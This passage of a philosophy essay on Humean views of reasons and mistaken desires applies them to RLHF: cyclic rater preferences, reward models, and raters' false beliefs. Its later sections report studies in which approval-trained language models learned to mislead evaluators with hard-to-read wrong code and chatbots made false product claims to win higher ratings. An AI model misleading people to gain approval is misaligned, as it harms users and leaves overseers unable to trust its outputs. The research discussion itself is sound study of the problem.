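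Perhaps the fault lies in the combination, as it did with the ruler who would not kill his rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Unlike Ravi, who holds both beliefs at the same time, the man never has his two preferences on the same day. The entry notes a dispute over whether coherence requirements apply at a single time or across time. If they apply only at a single time, the man has broken none of them and has merely changed his mind, though in a way he could have predicted.

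### The bowl of chili

Street, who bases people's reasons on their own judgments about reasons, has a rule for deciding between judgments that conflict. *Applications in Metaethics* illustrates it with Beth, who has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili in front of her contains peanuts. She judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. If both judgments settled what she has reason to do, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it.

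According to Street, the more deeply held judgment takes precedence. A judgment's depth depends on how strongly the person holds it and how central it is among her judgments about reasons. Beth's judgment about living a long life supports many of her other judgments and is supported by them. Hardly any of her other judgments depend on her judgment about the chili, so she has conclusive reason not to eat it.

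Beth is also making a factual error. Her two judgments conflict only because of a fact she does not know, and someone could correct her by telling her about the peanuts. But that fact alone does not determine whether she should give up the chili or the long life. To decide that, a Humean has to compare how much each matters to her.

The rule might also help with the man and his £50. If his wish to wait for the £100 is connected with plans for a home and a family, while his later wish for cash today is connected with nothing else, then the wish for cash is mistaken. For a man who has always lived for the day, the wish to wait may be the mistaken one. A Humean can therefore sometimes say which self is mistaken without claiming that patience is better than impatience. The answer is less clear when the two measures of depth give different results, as when someone has an intense craving that is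 connected with little else in his life.

Selim Berker makes much the same objection to this rule as to Street's argument about the flight to Rome. Street says that the rule brings in no values from outside, because we are asking about Beth's reasons, and we should in an important sense identify Beth with what she values most strongly and centrally. Berker replies that this again makes an assumption about reasons, that Beth's identity determines her reasons. As before, a Humean such as Hubin can accept the criticism. Berker adds that Street will need more rules for conflicts among three or more judgments, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use depth to break a circle.

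### Soup or salad

Depth cannot settle a conflict between two judgments that are equally shallow. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a woman at lunch who judges that, all things considered, she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. She knows that she cannot have both. She holds both judgments at once rather than wavering between them, and nothing else in her life depends on either.

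Street holds that someone who knowingly accepts such a contradiction is not really making either judgment. Since Street also thinks that reasons come from judgments, her view implies that the woman has no reason to have the soup or the salad. This is hard to believe, because both are cheap, tasty and filling, and the woman does judge that she ought to have lunch. A more natural view is that both her judgments are mistaken and she has some reason to have either dish.

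Street might say that if the woman ought to have lunch, she ought to have the soup or the salad, and so has some reason to have each. But this brings back the problem about hunger and suicide that Street would face if she extended her rule about means. Street is willing to accept surprising conclusions about people with strange but perfectly coherent values. The woman at lunch is not coherent, though, and she needs advice about how to resolve her confusion.

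The problem arises because Street starts from people's overall judgments. A Humean who starts from desires can say that the woman wants something tasty and filling, and that either dish would provide it. On this view, she has some reason to have each dish and no more reason to have one than the other, so she can toss a coin. This answer does not help the woman with the three drinks, whose overall preferences conflict even though she has no false beliefs about them.

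### Three raters in a circle

Developers who train AI systems on people's choices find circles in their data too, but a circle in the data need not come from an inconsistent person. Suppose three people rate answers A, B and C:

- Dora prefers A to B and B to C.
- Emil prefers B to C and C to A.
- Faye prefers C to A and A to B.

Dora, Emil and Faye each have a consistent ranking. But Dora and Faye prefer A to B, Dora and Emil prefer B to C, and Emil and Faye prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. This is called Condorcet's paradox. One inconsistent rater who compared each pair many times, and chose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, would produce the same totals.

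A reward model, which gives each answer a single score, cannot represent these majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the log odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier people are to choose one answer than the other. The differences round any circle must add up to nothing:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

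In this case people are twice as likely to choose the preferred answer in each pair, so the log odds are ln 2, or about 0.69, and they add up to about 2.08 round the circle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can exactly reproduce the log odds if and only if the log odds add up to zero round every circle. Otherwise, the fitted scores leave out the circular part. Here the log odds are entirely circular, so if developers collect equally many choices for each pair, all three answers get the same score. The formula then predicts that people will split evenly over every pair, although Dora, Emil and Faye all have definite preferences. The scores also don't show whether a rater has made a mistake.

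*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result also depends on which pairs the developers ask about. Suppose they compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The fitted scores then put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, which implies that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. Leaving out a different pair would put a different answer on top.

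Scores can reverse a ranking even when the majorities do not form a circle. In an example of Xing's, about 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but B gets the highest score because it beats C by so much.

### How often do ratings go in circles?

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues found circles like Dora, Emil and Faye's among professional designers. For *TASTE* (2026), they asked two groups of five designers to compare images from four AI image generators, two at a time. They found no circles in any one designer's released choices, although each designer kept choosing until their ranking settled, which may have removed some circles. But a group's majority preferences formed a circle on between 6.2 and 15 per cent of prompts, depending on what the designers were judging. Random rankings would have produced circles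 on about 21 per cent. Camps with opposed but consistent tastes should produce even more, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual variation.

Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Measured by squared log odds, 4.2 per cent of the pattern in the votes was circular, against an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where all circularity came from chance. Chance would produce a share that large less than once in a hundred times, though Xing warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts could have produced it. Because only a small share was circular, a single set of scores loses rather little here, and there can still be a clear favourite. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat each of the other models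 selected in another sample of votes from the site, even though the votes did not fit a complete ranking.

Individual raters are often inconsistent in a simpler way, by changing their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6 per cent of those where they had at first found one answer slightly better. Such changes are not circular preferences. If someone picks each of two answers half the time, equal scores describe her choices correctly.

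Some people who give inconsistent answers may have had no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as "non-attitudes", answers people give without having a real preference. If they are right, the rater has made no error about the greeting, but anyone who treats all three scores as evidence of what the rater wants is mistaken.

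A rater can choose in a circle without believing anything false. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a set of circular preferences for testing by switching criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. A person who judged each pair by whichever difference struck her most could also choose in a circle, much as Maurice does with his holidays.

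The choices of language models raise the same question. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of jokes, people in a moral dilemma, cities and isotopes. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one ranking with random noise, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The isotope task asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, so a cycle of choices there must include at least one false answer, whereas a cycle of choices between jokes need not.

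Developers can make a reward model represent circular preferences. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a circular component to the usual score, which improved one small model's result on a test of reward models by 1.23 per cent. But predicting the choices better does not show whether the circle belongs to a person or to a group. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), when raters differ, developers cannot work out the underlying preferences from choices between pairs alone, and need people to rank three or more answers. Such rankings from Dora, Emil and Faye would have shown that they disagreed with one another but that each was consistent.

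## Which apparent mistakes can a Humean view not recognise?

People can have their facts right, rank their options consistently and take effective means to their ends, and still want something absurd or appalling. For example, Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He says the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits is the lesser good for oneself.

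Later philosophers have added similar characters. In *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares equally about every part of his future except its Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar.

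Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who tortures people for fun, as the Roman emperor did, and has no values that conflict with doing so. Williams's example is a patient who needs medicine but has no interest in being healthy.

Hume can explain why some of these preferences look like failures of reason. In his view, certain desires, such as the love of life, kindness to children and a general wish for what is good, are usually so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. When a violent passion overcomes one of these calm desires and someone takes a lesser good, onlookers therefore think that passion has overcome reason. Hume says that a trivial good can produce the stronger desire, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds because of its position. He calls the habit of letting calm passions prevail "strength of mind", so he can say that someone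 who takes the lesser good lacks it without saying that they have made an error.

### Parfit's objection

Parfit criticises what he calls the Deliberative Theory, on which any desire gives a person a reason if it would survive deliberation in which the person knows the facts and thinks clearly. Suppose that Hume's man owns a Doomsday Machine and that, after such deliberation, he would still want to destroy the world to save his finger. The theory then implies that it would be rational for him to do so. Parfit thinks that anyone who rejects this conclusion should reject the theory.

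A defender might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly could have such a desire. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender has built a judgement about which desires are irrational into the meaning of "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about people, it is hard to check. Even if the prediction came true, Parfit says, a complete theory of rationality ought to include the claim that such desires are irrational, rather than depend on nobody having them.

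Parfit also understands reasons differently. When he helps someone, his reason is that the person needs help, not that he wants to help. In most cases, he says, a person's reason is whatever makes the thing worth wanting, so it would be irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. Hume thought that reasoning concerns only what is true or false, but Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. On his view, someone who finds no mistake in the man's choice of a Tuesday has overlooked the plainest reason against it, that the agony will be much worse. Parfit (1995) makes the same point about people who make an ordeal worse by putting it off, since the delay will not make the pain "any less ours".

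He does not condemn every odd desire. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. Thomas Nagel's imagined wish that there should be parsley on the moon is, for Parfit, "an excellent whim". He reserves his clearest criticism for people who draw arbitrary lines. One imaginary man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. If he must choose between two weeks of pain in eleven months and three weeks of pain in thirteen, they count with him as

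two weeks in eleven months: 2 × 1 = 2  
three weeks in thirteen months: 3 × ½ = 1.5,

so he chooses the longer ordeal. A Humean can find something to say here, because two months later both ordeals will fall within the year and he will wish he had chosen the shorter one. But this is only a conflict between earlier and later preferences, like that of the man who waits for £100 and then takes £50.

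A Humean has less to say about Parfit's "Within-a-Mile-Altruism". A man gives generously to the victims of a flood less than a mile from his home, and nothing to victims a quarter of a mile further off. He gives them nothing because he cares less about them, not because he has a policy of limiting his giving. His preferences need not change over time, and he is not wrong about the distances or about how much anyone suffers. Parfit says it is irrational to care less about a stranger's suffering because the stranger is just over a mile away. A Humean can call the line arbitrary too, but cannot infer that the man is mistaken, since the line matters given his own desires.

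Parfit is more lenient towards people who care about nobody else, calling their attitude deplorable but perhaps not irrational. So an objectivist, who thinks that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone desires, needs a further claim to show that Caligula was irrational. One such claim, which Parfit leaves open in this chapter, is that reason requires each of us to care about the needs of others.

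### Owen Wingrave and the charge of "bluff"

Williams accepts that it is natural to say the patient has a reason to take the medicine. In *Internal and external reasons*, he suggests that people who say this are often thinking that "at some level he must want to be well". If the patient does want this, he has an internal reason, which he might discover by deliberating. If his indifference rested on a false belief, Williams could discount it as he discounts the desire to drink what is in the bottle of petrol. But if it rests on no false belief, and sound deliberation from his existing motivations could not lead him to want his health, Williams concludes that he has no internal reason to take the medicine. He adds that these are strong assumptions, which we seldom know to be true.

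A Humean about reasons could still hold that the medicine would be *good* for the patient, but a Humean about welfare would find this harder to say if none of the patient's present or future desires depended on his health.

Williams uses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, to show what is wrong with insisting that such a person still has a reason. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. He hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist. If his family knew this and still said that there is a reason for him to join, they would be claiming that he has an external reason, one that does not depend on his motives.

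Williams asks what Owen would come to believe if he accepted that he had a reason to enlist. A moving speech might make him want to enlist, but a defender of external reasons needs him to be moved because he is considering the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist whatever he wanted beforehand. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and Owen has none that would lead him to enlist. If he had one, his reason would be internal.

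One reply is that rational people have a general desire to do whatever they have reason to do, so Owen would be moved as soon as he believed he had a reason. Williams answers that this only puts off the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would be believing.

Williams grants that we can sensibly say many things to people who lack a motive we think they should have. We can call them cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent, or tell them that things would be a lot nicer if they were different. But philosophers who insist on phrasing the criticism as a claim about external reasons seem to want to say that the person is *irrational*. Williams calls this "bluff", because once we set aside the person's own motives, nothing is left to support it. Owen's relatives almost certainly do not mean that rational deliberation would make him want to be a soldier. If defenders of external reasons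 think the family's claim is false but similar claims are true, they have to explain why the same words should mean more when other people use them.

An objectivist need not agree with Owen's family. Parfit's theory allows him to say that nobody has a reason to fight the duels that a code of honour demands, even someone who believes in the code, and he could say the same about Owen's ancestors. The patient is a better test, because his health seems worth wanting in a way that a family tradition of soldiering may not. Parfit could also refuse to define a reason by what rational deliberation would lead someone to want. He later held that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something, and that the idea can't usefully be defined further. On this account, Owen would wrongly believe that his family's history counts in favour of enlisting. Williams thinks such talk is very unclear when it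 has no connection to a person's motives, while Parfit thinks nothing could be clearer than that agony gives us a reason to avoid it. The argument about bluff will not persuade anyone who shares Parfit's starting point.

### Street on imagining the man in detail

Sharon Street accepts that what people have reason to do depends on values that might have been different. As Walden describes this side of the dispute, if a person's own values give them no reason to avoid a certain pain or to ease someone's suffering, there is no ground for saying they have one. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, reports Street's two-part reply to Parfit. Street argues that nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony, so we wrongly generalise from our own case to people who do not. She adds that if we managed to imagine a consistent person who truly didn't care, we would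 stop thinking that person was mistaken.

Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street distinguishes two versions of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so he spends the week arranging for the agony to fall on Tuesday and then spends Tuesday trying to undo the arrangement. The second man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. He regards the pain with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might regard hot coals, so perhaps he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, and his choice of Tuesday looks less foolish.

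Chappell objects that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have his pain on the day when it will bother him least, which is an ordinary preference. To test the real thing, Chappell offers Indy a choice between

- intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that makes it feel exactly as bad as it would on any other day, perhaps by convincing him that it is Wednesday, and
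- moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks Indy is as irrational as Parfit's man seemed to be at first.

Chappell is right that Street makes Indy more reasonable by having him suffer less. But a Humean can accept that a man who chooses to suffer on Tuesday is utterly strange and still ask what he is wrong about. Chappell relies on our intuition that the man is irrational, which Street tries to explain away by arguing that we generalise from our own case. Indy also differs somewhat from the man Parfit described, who cares about pain in the normal way on Tuesday itself. Parfit's man is closer to the one in conflict with himself, and a Humean might have more to say to him, because by Tuesday afternoon he will badly want the pain to stop.

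Street takes a similar view of Caligula. She accepts that he is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people. He would be very unlike an ordinary tyrant, who also wants to be safe and admired and may feel some pity. Cruelty often conflicts with these concerns, so a Humean can give an ordinary tyrant reasons to stop. The coherent Caligula must care more about hurting people than about any of them. His strangeness may explain why our judgments about real tyrants mislead us about him. But his victims would suffer just as much, and an objectivist will say that their suffering was always the reason for him to stop.

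Michael Smith hopes to avoid the possibility of a Caligula who thinks everything through and still wants to hurt people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that all people would end up with the same desires if they were fully informed and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce objects that the desires people end up with depend on the desires they start with. Smith calls his own theory anti-Humean, and a Humean who agrees with Joyce has to accept that such a Caligula might exist.

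### Is it a mistake to ignore what one will want tomorrow?

Shemmer describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. He knows this and doesn't care. The question is whether he has a reason to be careful today.

Most subjectivists hold that only present desires are a fundamental source of reasons, a view Shemmer calls "currentism". On this view, the mountaineer has a reason to be careful only if something he wants now gives him one. David Sobel instead defends the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. Being in agony involves disliking it, which Sobel considers a kind of desire for it to stop. So anyone who is going to be in agony will have a reason to avoid it then, and the principle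 transfers that reason to the present. Sobel compares this to transferring a reason from an end to a means, which also directs existing reasons without inventing new ones.

The transfer principle would allow a Humean to say that Parfit's man makes a mistake on Monday when he arranges agony for Tuesday. Shemmer thinks that Sobel has not justified it. Sobel argues that the principle helps people serve their own concerns, but this assumes that a person's future concerns should count today, which the principle's critics doubt. Sobel adds that the earlier and later selves are the same person. Shemmer replies that a man's birthday ten years from now will be his own, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. Sobel's argument would also seem to make past desires count. Someone who once wanted a ditch to protect his house from floods would still have a reason to dig it after a hurricane had destroyed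 the house.

In *The Politics of the Self*, James Lenman imagines a more extreme case, in which creatures' lives consist of brief moments, each with concerns about itself and none about the others. Telling one of these moments that it belongs to the same creature as the next would not obviously give it a reason to care about the next one.

Another difficulty for Sobel is how much weight to give future reasons. Suppose a young man will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him. It is hard to believe that he must start working towards that life now. People also differ widely in how much weight they give their future needs, and we don't usually call them irrational for it. Shemmer says that if the one correct policy were to give future reasons the same weight as present ones, nobody would be rational.

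Currentists can still explain much of the authority that future desires seem to have. Many people have a general wish for their own future well-being, and if their well-being consists in getting what they will want, they already care about their future desires as such. People can also adopt policies. Someone who knows that wine clouds his judgment may decide never to drink more than two glasses and not to reconsider at the bar. But suppose the conversation at his table turns to drinking policies, he has plenty of time to think, and he now wants a third glass more than he wants to stay sober. An ordinary policy then gives him no reason to refuse it.

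Shemmer answers that people sometimes have reason to protect such a policy even from careful reconsideration, as a country protects its constitution. If changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for change has three-quarters of its usual force. Shemmer imagines Ilya, a twenty-year-old planning a road trip, who knows that his friends will press him to drive too fast and expects that he will then misjudge how much he cares about his own safety. Suppose that he really cares about avoiding an accident with a strength of 12 and about arriving early with a strength of 6, but that in the car these will seem to him to be 8 and 10. If he has resolved to count the wish to arrive early at three-quarters of its apparent strength, it comes to 7.5, which is less than 8, and he keeps to the limit. Without this resolution, he would speed up.

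A Humean can recognise Ilya's mistake, because Ilya has a false belief about how much he cares. The protection is justified only by what he really cares about now, so it does not help with the mountaineer, if he is right that his future means nothing to him, or with Parfit's man on Monday. On Shemmer's view, neither is mistaken today in ignoring what he will want tomorrow. On Sobel's view, both are mistaken, but even Sobel's principle gives Caligula no reason to stop if he will never want to, and the patient no reason to take the medicine if nothing he will ever want depends on it.

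### Criticism from other people's desires

It might seem that a Humean must therefore say that Caligula does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three claims that are hard to hold together:

- A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.
- An act is morally wrong for someone only if they have a reason not to do it.
- Some acts are morally wrong for anyone, whatever they desire.

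Philippa Foot rejected the second claim. A Humean who follows her can say that torture is wrong for Caligula even though he has no reason to avoid it, but must admit that condemning him need not give him a reason to change. Gilbert Harman rejected the third claim and held that moral duties vary with the person. J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary moral claims presuppose external reasons and are false because no such reasons exist.

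Caligula's victims want to live without pain, and most other people want this for them, so both have reason to restrain him. An AI system that helped him torture people would be serving an informed preference, but these people would have reason to stop it too. Williams also says we have reason to bring people up to care about more than themselves, for example because we care about such things ourselves. He thinks irrationality is not usually the trouble with egoists.

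A Humean can correct any of Caligula's false beliefs and tell him when his methods will fail. If he enjoys cruelty only because he thinks his victims feel nothing, his desire may disappear when he learns the truth. But suppose he knows that they suffer and wants their suffering for its own sake. A Humean can still call him cruel and help to lock him up, but cannot tell him that this desire is an error.

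## What happens when the people whose ratings train an AI system are misinformed?

A person who rates AI systems' answers can make the same kind of mistake as the man who takes petrol for gin. Suppose Priya wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. A language model writes one, and she approves it after seeing it sort two short lists, but it fails whenever a number occurs twice. She would still want a working program if she knew about the bug, but she wants this program only because she believes it works. Someone could correct her by showing her a list on which it fails.

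The man with the bottle will discover his mistake at the first sip, but Priya may never run the program again and discover hers. Her approval also affects other people, because in RLHF it raises the scores of similar programs, so the language model learns to write more of them.

Priya's approval of the program was an error only because she wanted a program that works. If she earned a fixed sum for each rating and only wanted to finish quickly, approving it after a glance might serve her ends well, though not the developers'. Researchers who want to measure raters' factual errors can therefore pay them more for correct answers. They also need a way to check the answers that does not depend on those raters.

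### Programs that pass the tests people think of

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) met both conditions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to win approval and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after the training.

For the programming part, ten students with Python experience judged programs written for algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program was correct if it passed them all. The students did not see these tests, but they had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests of their own. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

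In the reading part, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. Other readers had determined the right answers without a time limit.

In a pilot study, people wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so in training Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

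| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

People's approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the programs were correct hardly more often. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and more of them passed the students' tests. One student wrote four tests, saw a program pass all four and declared it certainly correct, although it passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests.

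Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and people's approval of wrong ones rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from what was rewarded rather than from training itself. But the programming reward used the two easiest tests in place of the students, so it included no student's mistaken verdict. This part of the experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers reward programs for passing a superficial check. It does not show how a person's false belief affects a trained model through their ratings.

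### A dispute over the reading results

Later work has cast doubt on the reading part. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the language model had received only the beginning of each story. They estimate that this was too little to answer the question in roughly 87 per cent of cases. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the models chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

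They then supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, among other changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text seems to explain why the original training failed to make answers more accurate, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell.

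Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long articles. This is a fair point about raters, but the people in their own study had three minutes to look at the passage, which the reward model could not see.

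Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so the evaluators' measured errors still stand. They dispute whether ordinary RLHF would have produced the answers that misled the evaluators. In the programming part, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect there. The rise from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent is therefore the more reliable result, though it rests on ten students and only just reaches statistical significance. The critics do not doubt that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it does.

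### Rating an answer after seeing where it leads

Priya could have found the bug by looking harder, but sometimes a rater cannot find the mistake this way because the value of an answer depends on what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who asks a chatbot which television to buy. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, she has to predict how well the television will suit her, and the chatbot's answers have shaped her prediction.

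Suppose that she needs a screen with 8K resolution and that none of the three sets in the shop has one. By the measure of her own desires, let a suitable television be worth +1, an unsuitable one −1, and going home without one 0. If the chatbot's answer is that set A has 8K, and this makes her 90 per cent sure of it, buying set A looks to her to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8.

If she learns the truth instead, she buys nothing and gets 0. So she will tend to rate the false answer higher, and training on such ratings will favour it. Once the television is in her living room, she will value the false answer at −1 and still value the true one at 0.

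Liang and colleagues propose to collect the rating at this later point. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate what the shopper does and what results, then shows the rater this outcome before asking for a rating. In their training runs, a language model also gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. Satisfaction and real value both rose when the ratings were given in hindsight.

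They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They questioned one of the chatbots about three products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Liang and colleagues scored "true utility" as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable item by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable item was £400 scored 0.8.

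| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer could not have told the two chatbots apart by their immediate ratings alone. Among people who used the first, satisfaction at the end of the conversation had no detectable connection with how well they had done. The negative average means that, on the whole, these shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

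Hindsight removes the false belief that the chatbot's own answers produced. The simulation is based on the facts about the product, not on what the shopper heard, so a false answer cannot improve the outcome that the rater sees. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its inaccuracies do not depend on the answer. An inaccurate simulation can still lead raters to reward bad advice. If it wrongly showed ordinary screens displaying 8K films, raters would be pleased with a chatbot that recommended ordinary screens.

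Hindsight also cannot correct beliefs about consequences that raters are never shown. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a shopper who left because they were falsely told that no set was suitable would have kept thinking the service was good. Buyers learned whether the item met their requirement, but someone who had overpaid would not have learned that a cheaper one would also have met it. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages over a long time.

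The researchers also gave the participants a requirement to shop for, instead of letting them shop for something they wanted. This made it possible to score their purchases, but it means that "true utility" measures success in an assigned task.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people's ratings of everyday chatbot conversations change with hindsight. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Of the 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating. When people changed their rating of how far they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it, and they said this was because they had checked other sources or looked at the options again. These reasons suggest that they had corrected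 a belief rather than just changed their minds about what they wanted. But the sample was very small, and the extension could not establish that anyone had acted on the chatbot's advice.

### False beliefs about the system in training

A rater who understands an answer fully can still be wrong about the system that will learn from the rating. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff. In the other, it takes a longer road away from the edge. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly rates the cliff road higher because it is quicker. If the trained car actually wobbles, that rating trains it to take a road where it may fall off the cliff.

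In a simpler case of theirs, a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a point from which the system either wins (+1) or loses (−1). If p is the probability that the system will win from there, the risky option is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it is better than the safe one only when p is above 0.5. A rater who thinks p is 0.9 values the risky option at +0.8 and prefers it. If p is really 0.3, that option is worth −0.4, and the safe one was better. A rater who underestimates the system's chances makes the opposite mistake and teaches it to pass up something it could have won.

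Whether this is the rater's error depends on what the rater was trying to do. A rater who chose the cliff road in order to produce a good car made a means-end error. If the developers asked only which clip showed the better drive, the rater may have answered correctly. In that case, the developers made the mistake of treating the answer as advice about how their car should drive.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. They compare the rater's estimate of how much an action is worth with the estimate that a rater would make who knew how good the system could become through this training. If the two differ by an amount δ for a single action in a single situation, the total reward that the trained system can expect falls by at most

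δ / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to each step of the future relative to the step before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the rater's error. It can also be nothing, since a wrong estimate matters only if it changes which option the rater prefers. The proof assumes raters who always choose the option they think better, and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation. Large neural networks do not work like this, because training them on one situation changes what they do in others.

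In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained a system to cross a grid with cliffs in it, and varied how often it moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it would. The system generally scored best with accurate raters. When it never moved at random, it scored 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 1.71 with one who assumed random moves 30 per cent of the time. But when it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, it scored higher with a rater who assumed it never did (3.11) than with an accurate one (1.47).

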